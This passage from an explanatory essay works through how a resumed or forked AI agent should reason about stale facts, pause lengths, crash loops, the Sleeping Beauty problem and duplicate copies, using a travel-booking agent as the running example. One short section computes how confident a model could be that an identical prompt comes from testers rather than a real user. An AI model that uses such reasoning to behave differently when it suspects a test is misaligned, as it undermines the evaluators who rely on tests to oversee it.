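where s sets the timescale and k the shape. The lapse rate is constant if k = 1, rises with time if k is greater than 1, and falls if k is smaller. Setting k to 1 makes q₇₅ about 4.8 times q₂₅, which gives the travel agent a quick test. If it thinks a quarter of such hotel offers are gone after five days and three quarters after ten, the ratio is only 2, so an offer that has lasted a week is more likely to disappear on the next day than a new one is.

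Other facts change back. A second hotel had a room free on 1 June, and since then it may have filled up and had cancellations several times. The standard model is a continuous-time Markov chain, in which the chance of each change depends only on the present state. As *Intrusion Detection using Continuous Time Bayesian Networks* (2014) sets out, one puts the rates of change between states in a matrix Q, and the probabilities after a time t are

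P(t) = P(0) exp(Qt)

where exp is the matrix exponential. With two states the formula is simple. If the hotel goes from free to full at rate α and from full to free at rate β, then

P(free at t | free at 0) = β/(α + β) + α/(α + β) × exp(−(α + β)t)

Suppose α is 0.1 per day and β is 0.3 per day. After an hour, the hotel almost certainly still has a room. After 30 days, the exponential term is nearly zero and the probability is 0.75, the long-run share of days on which this hotel has a room. Averaged over the two pause lengths, the probability is about 0.92. As a fact of this kind ages, the probability that it still holds approaches its long-run value. A half-life formula would instead keep lowering the agent's confidence toward zero, which would be a mistake if the agent read that score as the probability that the hotel has a room.

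### When the agent cannot see the fact directly

Often the agent has only an imperfect sign of the fact it cares about. For example, an outdated page on the hotel's website may show "confirmed" for a booking that has lapsed. The agent can then use a Bayesian filter, which resembles Schwarz's shifting rule. It predicts how the world may have changed, then corrects the prediction by conditioning on the new observation. *Conjugacy properties of time-evolving Dirichlet and gamma random measures* (2016) describes the same two steps for a process that runs continuously between observations, with the prediction covering whatever interval has passed.

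 That paper takes the interval as known, whereas a resumed agent has to carry the pause length along as a second unknown:

P(s′, t | o) ∝ P(o | s′) × P(t) × Σₛ b(s) Pₜ(s → s′)

Here b(s) is the agent's credence, when it stopped, that the world was in state s, Pₜ(s → s′) is the probability that a pause of length t takes the world from s to s′, and o is the new observation. The agent sums the results over all values of t to get its credence about the booking alone.

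Suppose the website shows "confirmed" for 99% of live bookings and 20% of lapsed ones. After seeing "confirmed", the agent's credence that the booking survives rises from 0.71 to 0.92, and its credence in the long pause drops from 0.30 to 0.09. A perfectly reliable page would have lowered its credence in the long pause to 0.02. The agent has to average over t last, because if it did so first and kept only the 0.71, it could no longer use the website to update its estimate of the pause's length.

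### Revising and updating

If the agent finds no booking at all, its old belief may also have been wrong from the start. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon draw much the same distinction as Schwarz. They call a change in belief "revision" when the world has stayed the same and "update" when the world has changed.

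Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues illustrate the difference between revising and updating beliefs with a basket that holds either an apple or a banana. If someone learns that there was never a banana in it, she should revise her beliefs by discarding that possibility, and conclude that the basket holds an apple. If she learns instead that somebody has removed any banana that was in it, she should update her beliefs by working out what each possibility would have become, and conclude that the basket holds an apple or nothing.

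In *Generalized Update*, Boutilier (1995) argues that ordinary belief change needs both revision and update. A warehouse agent believes that it is snowing on Route 1 and expects its trucks to be late, but one arrives on time. The arrival is a change in the world, but it also suggests that there was no snow, in which case the agent should expect the other trucks on time too. An agent that only updates cannot draw this conclusion, because update gives it no way to reject an earlier possibility. Boutilier shows the same defect with litmus paper, which turns red in acid and blue in a base. Someone who dips the paper into an unknown liquid and sees it turn blue should conclude that the liquid is a base. Under Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules for update, she must also keep the possibility that it was an acid and something extraordinary happened.

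In Boutilier's alternative, the agent looks for the most plausible explanation of what it observes. An explanation consists of an earlier situation, an event and an outcome. Boutilier ranks explanations by plausibility and notes that the ranking corresponds to a product of probabilities:

P(situation) × P(event | situation) × P(outcome | situation, event)

Suppose the travel agent was 95% confident when it stopped that the hotel had accepted the booking. When it resumes, it finds no booking. Its credence that there never was one rises from 5% to 15%, and its credence in the long pause rises to 88%, rather than the 99% it would reach if it were sure of its notes. It then reads a clock. If only an hour has passed, a lapse is so improbable that the agent should be 93% confident that its notes were wrong. If 30 days have passed, it should be 5% confident that they were wrong, and the booking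 has almost certainly lapsed.

So the length of the pause largely determines whether the agent should correct its record of the past or just update it. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* notes that new evidence alone often cannot show which is right. A reasoner who believes that a bird has a broken wing and then gets evidence that the wing is sound cannot tell from that evidence whether the wing has healed or was never broken.

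Formal theories often assume this difficulty away. *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (2014) gives conditions for an update followed by a revision, but they hold only if the agent's record of actions is infallible and nobody else acts, and a resumed agent can't rely on either assumption. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, likewise find that Katsuno and Mendelzon's notion of update depends on strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. The Bayesian filter avoids having to choose between update and revision, since its prediction step serves as the update and its correction step as the revision.

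### When a check is worth its cost

The agent could remove much of this uncertainty by checking, but checks cost time and money. Let p be its credence that the booking has lapsed. It is about to buy the customer a nonrefundable ticket that will be wasted if she has no room, at a loss of L. Declining to buy costs D, because the price will go up. A reliable check costs c. The expected costs are

- buy now: pL
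- decline: D
- check, then buy only if the booking stands: c + pD

Suppose a resumed agent may need to make a purchase that costs D to prevent a loss of L, and a check that costs c would show whether the purchase is needed. If p is the probability that it is needed, checking is the cheapest option when c < p(L − D) and c < (1 − p)D. The first condition makes checking cheaper than doing nothing, and the second makes it cheaper than buying without checking. If L is $300, D is $40 and c is $3, both conditions hold when p is between about 1.2% and 92.5%.

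| What the agent knows about the pause | p | Buy now | Decline | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It lasted an hour | 0.004 | $1.25 | $40.00 | $3.17 |
| One hour (0.7) or 30 days (0.3) | 0.288 | $86.39 | $40.00 | $14.52 |
| It lasted 30 days | 0.950 | $285.06 | $40.00 | $41.01 |

After an hour, the agent should buy without checking the booking. After 30 days, it should decline without checking, because the booking is so unlikely to have survived. If it is unsure how long the pause was, it should check, but it can do better still by reading a clock first. It will then buy with probability 0.7, at an expected cost of $1.25, and decline with probability 0.3, at a cost of $40, for an average of $12.87. A clock reading is therefore better than a booking check if the reading costs less than $1.65, and it also helps the agent judge every other fact in its notes.

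*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) analyzes the same kind of decision with the memory held fixed and the stakes varied. An agent that has had a shipping address on file for sixty days should use it unchecked for routine documents, but confirm it before shipping something valuable. As the possible loss grows, the best choice can move from acting to checking, and then, if the check is imperfect, to declining without a check. In the travel example, suppose a check is right 90% of the time. After a reassuring answer, the agent would still have credence 0.04 that the booking has lapsed. That remaining risk makes the check not worth $3 once the possible loss exceeds about $830.

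Wang and colleagues also explain the flaw in a natural way of scoring checks, which is to measure how much a check should reduce the expected loss from the planned purchase. Averaged over the possible answers, the expected loss from that same purchase doesn't change, so the score can never be positive. A check is useful only if some answer would change what the agent does.

They built a system on this principle and tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for tool-using agents. It spent 33.9% less on checks than a static policy with the same information, and neither approved a harmful action in the cases where the researchers could evaluate the decision. In a second environment, AppWorld, a simpler version saved 21.3%, but it approved harmful actions in 7.89% of such cases, and the agent completed slightly fewer tasks than under the static policy. The savings also depend on sensible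 estimates of the losses. Wang and colleagues warn that a mistaken estimate silently shifts the point at which an agent declines to act.

Some checks require asking a person, and *Value of Information* (2026) counts the user's annoyance at too many questions as one drawback of checking. A customer who comes back after a month may be glad to confirm her dates, but she won't want to confirm every line of the agent's notes.

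### Events that leave no trace

No search of the files will reveal some of what the agent missed. Suppose customers silently give up on a trip at a rate of 0.02 a day. Averaged over the two pause lengths, the agent's credence that this customer has given up should be about 0.14. If she would have left no sign of it, an empty inbox is just as probable either way, so for a given pause length it tells the agent nothing about her decision. In general, if an event has probability p and would leave a visible trace with probability d, then after finding no trace the agent's credence in the event should be

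p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

This equals p when d is 0, and falls to 0 as d approaches 1.

The agent can still learn about such events indirectly. If a clock shows that only an hour has passed, its credence that she has given up drops to less than 0.001. If the clock shows that 30 days have passed, that credence rises to 0.45. The lapsed booking would have nearly the same effect as the 30-day reading, because it is also evidence of a long pause.

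An agent can also easily overlook changes that have since reversed. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe extrapolation, in which an agent infers unseen changes from a series of observations, typically by assuming that things stay the same unless something changes them. That assumption works well over an hour but is less safe over a month. Suppose the agent finds after 30 days that the second hotel has a room free, as it did on 1 June. At the rates given above, the chance of finding a room free after 30 days was 0.75, and the chance that the hotel never filled up in between was 0.05. The agent should therefore be about 93% confident (1 − 0.05/0.75) that the hotel was full at some point during the pause, even though it looks the same as before.

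## Is being resumed evidence of anything?

In the examples so far, the operator resumed the travel agent once after each stop. Software that restarts crashed programs automatically can get stuck in a crash loop, in which it keeps loading the same checkpoint and the program keeps crashing. An agent in such a loop would read the same notes each time, and nothing in them would show how often this had happened. Because a looping agent may read the notes thousands of times and a healthy agent reads them only once, an agent reading them might wonder whether that alone is a reason to suspect a loop.

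### The Sleeping Beauty problem

The Sleeping Beauty problem in philosophy is a small version of this puzzle. On Sunday, researchers tell Beauty that they will put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they will wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget Monday, and wake her again on Tuesday. She cannot tell the two days apart. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

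Arnold Zuboff devised cases of this kind in unpublished work, and Robert Stalnaker named them. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein published a version in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). They described two ways of forming beliefs. One matches credences to the long-run proportions of awakenings and gives 1/3 for heads. The other divides the probability of each outcome among its awakenings and gives 1/2. They wrote that they had no firm view about which was right. Elga argued for 1/3 in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000), which prompted much of the later work on updating self-locating beliefs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

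Elga specifies that the drug returns Beauty's beliefs to what they were just before she first fell asleep. A rollback does the same to an AI agent's beliefs.

### The argument for one third

When Beauty wakes, she could be in any of three situations: heads and Monday (H₁), tails and Monday (T₁), or tails and Tuesday (T₂). Elga's argument has two steps.

First, suppose she learned that the coin had landed tails. She would then know that she was in T₁ or T₂, and she should give them equal credence because they feel exactly alike. Learning this only rules out H₁, so P(T₁) must have equaled P(T₂) before she learned it.

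Second, the researchers will wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could just as well toss it on Monday night. Suppose they do, and Beauty learns it is Monday. A fair coin is about to be tossed, so her credence in heads should be 1/2. That means P(H₁) = P(T₁). All three credences are therefore equal, so each must be 1/3.

This is a strange result, because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up. Elga agrees that she has learned nothing new about the world. His explanation is that the date has become relevant to the coin. She now thinks it may be Tuesday, and if it is, the coin certainly landed tails. Her credence in heads is an average over the two days:

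P(heads) = P(Monday) × P(heads | Monday) + P(Tuesday) × P(heads | Tuesday) = 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3

On Sunday she is already certain that her credence in heads will be 1/3 on Monday, yet her Sunday credence is still 1/2, so thirders have to give up the Reflection Principle in this case.

Piccione and Rubinstein give a rationale for treating waking as evidence. It starts with four equally likely combinations of coin result and day. Beauty is awake in three of them, so waking rules out heads and Tuesday and leaves each of the others with a probability of 1/3. A halfer can reply that Beauty could never have found herself awake in the heads and Tuesday case, so she learns nothing by finding that she isn't in it.

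### The arguments for one half

David Lewis replied to Elga in 2001. Beauty was certain to wake, so in Lewis's view waking tells her nothing about the coin, and her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. Lewis accepted Elga's first step, which splits the remaining 1/2 evenly between T₁ and T₂, but rejected the second. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, she rules out T₂, and conditionalization gives

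P(heads | Monday) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3

So a halfer of Lewis's kind who learns that it is Monday must be 2/3 confident that a fair coin will land heads, even if nobody has tossed it yet. Lewis accepted this because he thought the news gives Beauty evidence about the future, namely that she is not now in it. Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, objects that Lewis gives no reason why learning that it is Monday should change her confidence in heads when learning that the experiment has begun does not.

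Bostrom also makes the consequence more extreme. Suppose the researchers will toss the coin ten times after Beauty's first awakening, and will wake her on about a million days in total unless every toss lands heads. The probability of ten heads is 1/1024, but if Beauty reasons as Lewis did and then learns that this is her first awakening, she should be more than 99% confident that all ten tosses will land heads.

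Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, defends Lewis's numbers. Zhang argues that tossing the coin on Monday night changes the problem, because when Beauty hears that it is Monday, she also learns that nobody has tossed the coin yet. If the toss took place on Sunday, Zhang holds, the same news should raise her credence in heads to 2/3. But the calculation behind that figure starts from a credence of 1/2 in heads, which is the point in dispute. Halpern gives the same calculation and warns that it cannot support the halfer answer for this reason. It shows only that someone who already accepts 1/2 can consistently reject Elga's second step.

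Double halfers avoid the 2/3 by keeping Beauty's credence in heads at 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday. In Bostrom's version, the moments before and after she hears the news are different situations. Afterward, she knows she is in one of two informed moments, one after heads and one after tails, and she divides her credence equally between them. Her earlier credence of 2/3 in heads, given that it was Monday, no longer applies because it was about uninformed moments.

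Halpern's model supports this distinction. A message that gives the day changes Beauty's local state, which puts her in a different information set. Halpern borrows an example from Thomason to show that the probability of something given a fact can differ from its probability once someone learns that fact. A man who thinks his wife is much cleverer than he is may be convinced that he would never find out if she were unfaithful. But if he learns that she has been unfaithful, he has found out.

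The drawback of the double-halfer view is that Beauty cannot plan her response to news in the usual way, by asking what she would believe if the news were true. She gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the supposition that it is Monday, but 1/2 when someone tells her it is Monday.

### Two rules for weighing histories

The two main answers come from the Halpern–Tuttle and Elga-based methods, which apply to any agent. Let K be the agent's information set and R(K) the set of histories that pass through K. Let Pr(r) be the probability of history r before the agent takes its present situation into account, and n(r) the number of points in K that lie on r.

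The halfer rule is the Halpern–Tuttle method, with the credences rescaled to sum to 1:

P_half(r) = Pr(r) / Σ Pr(r′)

The sum runs over the histories in R(K). Halpern and Tuttle leave open how to divide a history's credence among its points. An even split gives each of the two tails awakenings a credence of 1/4, which matches Lewis's answer.

The thirder rule is the Elga-based method, which counts a history once for each point:

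P_third(r) = n(r) Pr(r) / Σ n(r′) Pr(r′)

For Beauty, n is 1 for heads and 2 for tails, so the probability of heads is (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/2) = 1/3.

By Halpern's Lemma 3.1, if the halfer splits credence evenly along each history, the two rules give the same credences if and only if every history in R(K) with nonzero probability contains the same number of points in K. Uncertainty about the time is therefore not enough to make the rules disagree; the agent must also be unsure how many times it will be in its present state.

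### A crash loop

Halpern tests the thirder answer on a lopsided version of the problem, with 9,900 awakenings on the unlikely outcome. The travel agent could face the same odds after a crash. With probability 0.99, the software restores it once and it runs normally. With probability 0.01, a fault crashes it soon after every restart, and the software starts it 9,900 times from one checkpoint. The agent knows these odds, but its notes are identical each time. The thirder rule gives the fault a credence of

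(9,900 × 0.01) / (1 × 0.99 + 9,900 × 0.01) = 99 / 99.99 ≈ 0.99

The halfer rule leaves it at 0.01.

| | Heads, when Beauty wakes | Heads, after she learns it is Monday | Fault, when the agent resumes | Fault, after it learns this is its first resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Lewis's halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.01 | About 0.000001 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

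Halpern offers the example as a reason to doubt Elga's argument. An agent that was almost certain there was no fault becomes almost certain that there is one, although it knew that it would resume in either case. Bostrom raises a similar worry with the example of a philosopher who must choose between two theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers. Reasoning like a thirder, the philosopher concludes that this theory is a trillion times more likely and tells the physicists not to bother with their experiment. A thirder agent could face this problem in practice. If it initially saw a one-in-a-million chance of being in a loop of a billion restarts, it would be 99.9% confident on resuming that it was in one.

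Frequencies support both answers. Suppose the operator runs 100 tasks and one has the fault. The 99 healthy tasks produce 99 resumptions and the faulty one produces 9,900, so the fault affects 1% of tasks but accounts for 99% of resumptions. If the agent wrote "I am in a crash loop" every time it resumed, it would be right at 99% of resumptions. If the operator counted one answer per task, the same policy would be wrong for 99 of the 100 tasks. Halpern's explanation is that "how often" normally means the same thing whether one counts trials or times, but here it doesn't.

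Zhang thinks that counting awakenings confuses probability with weight. If a game pays $1 for heads and $2 for tails, about a third of the winnings over many rounds will come from heads, but that doesn't make the probability of heads 1/3. This is true, and no thirder thinks restarts make the fault itself more common. However, someone who drew a dollar at random from those winnings should be 1/3 confident that it came from heads. The two sides disagree about whether an agent should treat its present resumption as a random draw of this kind.

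Bostrom argues that it should when the draw is from resumptions that really happen. If Beauty goes through the experiment many times and can't tell which run she is in, there really are about twice as many tails awakenings as heads awakenings, and Bostrom's model gives heads a credence close to 1/3. With only two runs, it gives 5/12. The same model gives these figures for the crash loop, if the agent cannot tell which task in a series it is working on:

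| Tasks in the series | Credence that the present task has the fault |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

The figures rise because a longer series is more likely to include at least one loop, and one loop is enough to produce most of the resumptions. This answers the argument from repeated trials, but it makes the agent's opinion about this task depend on how many other tasks the operator runs, even though a fault in one has no effect on the rest. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, adds that Beauty might remember how many runs she has completed. Bostrom's model would then give her 1/2 in every run, even though two thirds of her awakenings would still follow tails.

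Bets do not settle the question either, because the bets Beauty should accept depend on how she should make decisions as well as on what she should believe.

### When the rules agree

A restart counter makes the two rules agree if the harness stores it outside the checkpoint and prints it in the resumption notice. If the counter is 1, the information set contains one point from the healthy history and one from the faulty history, so by Lemma 3.1 both rules assign the fault a probability of 0.01. If the counter is 2 or more, only the faulty history remains possible, and both rules assign the fault a probability of 1.

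The number should be in the first text the agent reads. If an agent that reasons like Lewis resumes without the number and asks for it later, the agent will already have a credence of 0.01 in the fault, and learning that this is its first resumption will lower that credence to about one in a million.

A clock also makes the rules agree, though not always on the same figure. Suppose the fault restarts the agent once a minute for 9,900 minutes, while a healthy agent resumes just once, in a minute that is equally likely to be any of the 9,900. The agent then reads a timestamp. The fault made a resumption at that minute certain, whereas without the fault its probability was only 1 in 9,900. Each history that fits the timestamp contains one such resumption, so both rules give

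0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/9,900) ≈ 0.99

The agent's credence would rise from 0.01 to 0.99 whatever minute the clock showed, so a halfer agent can predict the change before reading the clock. This weakens the complaint that only thirders change their minds in ways they could have predicted. But if a healthy agent always resumed in the first minute, the clock would work just like the counter.

The two rules may agree after a single clean pause. The hour-long and month-long pauses in the earlier example each contain one resumption, so both rules leave the travel agent's credences at 0.7 and 0.3. This assumes that we count only the moments when the agent is running. If the harness adds no notice, the agent's state is the same throughout storage, and a literal use of the thirder rule would count every stored hour in favor of the long pause. That would be a mistake, because a stored agent isn't forming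 beliefs.

The disagreement returns if a longer wait involves more resumptions. Suppose the software starts the agent every hour to check for a reply from the customer. If there is none, the software discards the agent's work and keeps the old checkpoint. An hour's wait contains one check and a 30-day wait contains 720. During a check, a halfer agent is still 30% confident that the wait is long, while a thirder agent is 99.7% confident. The software could prevent the disagreement by adding a line to the notes after each check.

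### Conditioning on every detail

Neal reaches the thirder answer without counting awakenings directly. Under full non-indexical conditioning, an agent conditions on the fact that someone, at some time, has exactly its memories and perceptions, down to the smallest detail. It leaves out only the indexical facts that these memories and perceptions are its own and that it has them now.

Neal points out that Beauty's two awakenings would never be exactly alike. On Monday a fly on the wall might crawl up, and on Tuesday it might crawl down. Her pulse would differ too. Let ε be the tiny probability that a given awakening matches her present experience in every detail. If the coin landed heads, there was one chance for this experience to occur. If it landed tails, there were two, with a combined probability of almost exactly 2ε. So

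P(heads | details) = (1/2 × ε) / (1/2 × ε + 1/2 × 2ε) = 1/3

On this account, the details of an awakening are evidence about the coin, even though the bare fact of waking still is not. The details are evidence because a history with more awakenings is more likely to include one with those particular details.

This calculation has the same form as Halpern's halfer rule. Both condition on the claim that the agent's present state occurs at some point in the history. Their answers differ because Halpern models Beauty's awakenings as identical states, while Neal treats them as different. The halfer rule is therefore sensitive to details that seem to have nothing to do with the question. Suppose the harness prints a random code in every resumption notice, chosen afresh from M equally likely codes. A healthy history contains the code that the agent now sees with probability 1/M, and a faulty one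 contains it at least once with probability q = 1 − (1 − 1/M)^9,900. The halfer rule then gives

P_half(fault) = 0.01q / (0.01q + 0.99/M)

| Possible codes | Halfer rule | Thirder rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A meaningless code should not change an agent's mind about a fault, so this is a good reason to prefer the thirder rule. Michael Titelbaum made a similar argument with two colors. A friend of Beauty's rolls a die to decide whether to show her red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. If Beauty sees red, she can rule out one of the four equally likely combinations of coin and die, and only one of the remaining three has heads. Her credence in heads is therefore 1/3, as it would be if she saw blue. Zhang accepts both figures but denies that they make her credence 1/3 before she looks,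 because after tails she sees both colors, on different days. Zhang is right that the two cases overlap and can't simply be averaged. But on Zhang's view, Beauty's credence would fall from 1/2 to 1/3 as soon as she saw the paper, whatever its color.

Neal also tests the halfer answer by adding a prince who sleeps in the same room as Beauty. The researchers wake him on both days whatever the coin shows, with the same loss of memory. If he wakes and finds Beauty awake, his credence in heads should be 1/3, since the chance of finding her awake was 1/2 after heads and 1 after tails. Neal argues that Beauty has the same information as the prince and should agree with him. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) uses a similar visitor, who also arrives at 1/3, in a version where tails produces a copy of Beauty. A halfer has to say that two people who share all their evidence can rationally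 disagree. The best defense is probably that the prince could have found Beauty asleep, but she could not have found herself asleep.

Another of Neal's cases involves no memory loss. A sailor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he will have a child with each of two women, who live in different ports. If it lands heads, he will have a child only with the woman whose port comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. A child of his who knows all this except the order of the ports should be 1/3 confident of being his only child, because the child was certain to be born if the coin landed tails but only half as likely to be born if it landed heads. If the child then learns that the mother's port is listed first, that credence rises to 1/2, just as a thirder's credence in heads does on learning that it is Monday. The analogy is less secure than the arithmetic, because the child might never have been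 born, whereas Beauty was bound to wake at least once.

Neal regards two exactly identical awakenings as arguably impossible for a human being, but they are possible for software. If a harness restarts a program from the same checkpoint with the same input and random seed, the program can go through the same states every time. Full non-indexical conditioning then gives the fault a probability of 0.01, while the thirder rule still gives 0.99. In practice, a timestamp or request number is enough to make the restarts differ, and many language models choose their words partly at random, so even restarts that begin identically soon produce different text. When restarts differ in such details, the halfer and thirder formulas both put the probability of the fault close to 0.99.

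### Is every chatbot session like this?

In *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV*, Borrill (2026) describes Beauty as a process that restarts with no record of its earlier runs, and writes that this "is the condition of any Claude session" (Claude is Anthropic's AI model). Many sessions do begin without any memory of earlier ones. But Beauty's problem is also that she can be in the same state more than once, and the number of times depends on the coin she is asked about.

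An ordinary chat rarely meets those conditions, because the model can read the earlier messages, and other sessions usually contain different text, which puts them in different information sets. Even if two sessions begin with the same words, the two rules disagree only about hypotheses that imply different numbers of such sessions. If a user asks a model to translate a menu, for example, the dishes on it don't depend on how many times anyone has made the same request.

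Some sessions do fit the Sleeping Beauty problem. A harness may resend a request after a network failure without marking it as a retry, and testers may run one prompt a thousand times, each time in a fresh session. Suppose a model thinks a prompt is equally likely to come from one user who sends it once or from testers who send it a thousand times. Under the thirder rule, the model should be 99.9% confident that it is in a test, but under the halfer rule it should be only 50% confident if the sessions are identical.

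## What if other copies were resumed from the same state?

Beauty wakes at most once on any day, and she forgets each awakening before the next begins. When an operator forks the travel agent, however, the copies run at the same time. Each has the same notes about the unanswered payment, the same task and possibly the same bank credentials, so ten copies that each decide to resend the payment will send it ten times.

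Forked copies also diverge, because each keeps what it learns after the fork. Once two copies have read different messages, they are in different information sets. They may pursue different goals, too. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) calls an agent self-interested if it calculates its reward only from its own private information, and states that if someone clones such an agent by mistake, neither copy can perfectly control the other.

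When they resume, though, the copies have not yet read anything different. Each faces a version of Beauty's question, which is whether the number of copies that would be in its state should affect how probable it thinks the fork is.

### Self-sampling and self-indication

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named two assumptions that answer this question differently. Under the self-sampling assumption, an observer should reason as if she were drawn at random from all the observers who actually exist, past, present and future, in her reference class, which is the group she counts as relevantly like herself. Under the self-indication assumption, she should reason as if she were drawn at random from all possible observers, weighted by how likely each is to exist.

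Suppose the operator is equally likely to have resumed the travel agent alone or with nine forks. All the copies read the same text, and the reference class is the running copies of this agent.

| The agent's situation | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| The original, running alone | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| The original, with nine forks running | 1/20 | 1/11 |
| One of the nine forks | 9/20 | 9/11 |

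Self-sampling gives each history a credence of 1/2 and divides it equally among the copies in that history. Self-indication gives equal credence to all eleven positions the agent could occupy, because the two histories are equally probable. The agent's credence that the forks exist is therefore 1/2 under self-sampling and 10/11 (about 0.91) under self-indication. Its credence that it is the original is 0.55 under self-sampling and 2/11 (about 0.18) under self-indication.

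Self-indication is the thirder rule with copies in place of awakenings. Self-sampling matches the halfer rule if the reference class contains only copies in exactly the agent's present state. (Beauty is one observer who wakes twice, so to apply self-sampling to her, one has to count moments of observation instead of observers. Bostrom proposed that refinement as well.)

Self-sampling gives a different answer with a wider reference class. Suppose the class also includes 90 unrelated agents that run in either case. A random member of the class is then in the travel agent's state with probability 1/91 if there are no forks and 10/100 if there are. Finding itself in that state should raise the agent's credence in the forks from 0.5 to 0.90. The self-sampling assumption includes no rule for deciding whether those 90 agents belong in the class, which is a serious weakness. Self-indication doesn't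 have this problem, provided the class includes every observer in the same state, but it favors any theory that implies more observers, a problem illustrated by Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher.

### When only the original has authority

Suppose the customer has authorized only the original to spend her money. If the agent must be 95% sure it is authorized before paying, it will not pay under either assumption, even when no other copy is running.

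Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem, because copies in the same state are equally confident of being the original and will therefore all pay or all hold back. If the agent pays whenever that confidence is above 50%, all ten copies pay under self-sampling, nine of them without authority, and none pays under self-indication. The agent's memory of receiving the authorization doesn't help either, because every copy has that memory.

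The operator can cancel the credential in the checkpoint and issue a new one to a single copy after resumption. That copy then knows it has authority, whatever it believes about the number of forks. The operator also doesn't have to decide which copy is the original. If the operator stopped the agent and then started all ten copies from the stored file, none has a better claim to be the original than the others. *How to Count AIs* describes the same difficulty in law, where the first question after an AI agent causes harm is which AI did it. This is hard to answer because AI systems can copy, split and merge.

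### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Under both self-sampling and self-indication, all ten copies deserve equal credence within the history that contains forks. Elga defends this even split in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). In his example, Dr. Evil learns from a message that the Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone, has created a duplicate of him called Dup, who has exactly the same experiences as he does. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now have credence 1/2 that he is Dup.

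Dup also remembers growing up as Dr. Evil, so Dr. Evil's memory of it doesn't show that he isn't Dup. Elga compares him to O'Leary, who wakes twice during a night in the trunk of his car and forgets the first awakening. Like Beauty after tails, O'Leary cannot treat having no memory of an earlier awakening as a sign that this is the first.

Elga's principle, Indifference, is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". Two centered worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the individuals at their centers cannot tell their situations apart. The principle therefore doesn't require anyone to give equal credence to living an ordinary life and to being a deceived brain in a vat in another possible world. It also doesn't determine how probable the fork is for the travel agent, and both halfers and thirders can accept it.

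To argue for the principle, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man named Al while he sleeps. They also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads and no effect on the duplication. Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Elga makes three claims about what Al should then believe:

1. P(heads) = 0.1
2. P(heads | I am Al) = 0.1
3. P(heads | heads and I am Al, or tails and I am the duplicate) = 0.1

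By the second claim, "tails and Al" is nine times as probable as "heads and Al", and by the third, so is "tails and duplicate". The two tails cases are therefore equally probable, at 0.45 each, and "heads and Al" has probability 0.05. Al's credence that he is Al is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5.

The third claim is the controversial one. Elga supports it with a variant in which the researchers wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma if the coin lands heads, and do the reverse if it lands tails. Elga holds that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads a credence of 0.1. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would conclude that the coin had landed heads, even if he were the duplicate.

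This comes close to assuming what Elga wants to prove. Let *a* be the credence in being Al that someone in this position would have before taking into account who was allowed to wake. When he finds himself awake, his credence in heads should be

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a))

This equals 0.1 only if *a* is 1/2. If *a* were 0.9, his credence in heads would be 0.5. So anyone who doubts the even split has the same reason to doubt the third claim.

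Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects the third claim on other grounds, by distinguishing risk from uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk because she has good reason to assign each number a particular probability. Whether an American city will suffer a nuclear attack this century is a matter of uncertainty, because nobody has good reason to assign it a particular probability. Weatherson thinks Al's ignorance of who he is resembles the nuclear case, and that treating it like roulette turns mere ignorance into a precise guide to action.

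Weatherson also shows how uncertainty can spread to the roll of a fair die. Mack rolls the die to decide which of six horses to bet on. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. When she hears Mack celebrating a win, she learns that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. She had good reason to assign a probability of 1/6 to the die landing on 2, but that outcome is now tied to whether horse 2 won, for which she has no definite probability. When Al wakes in the coma case, he likewise learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al.

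Weatherson would represent Al's state of mind with a set of probability functions. Al can treat the two possibilities alike by giving each the same range, such as 0.4 to 0.6, or even 0 to 1. If the travel agent used the full range of 0 to 1 for being the original among ten copies, its overall credence in being the original under self-sampling would range from 0.5 to 1.

We can defend splitting credence evenly among copies of a program without treating ignorance as evidence. Ten copies in identical states, exactly one of which is the original, will all report the same credence in being the original. A report of 0.1 minimizes their average squared error. This assumes that every copy's error counts equally, which a designer responsible for all ten has good reason to accept.

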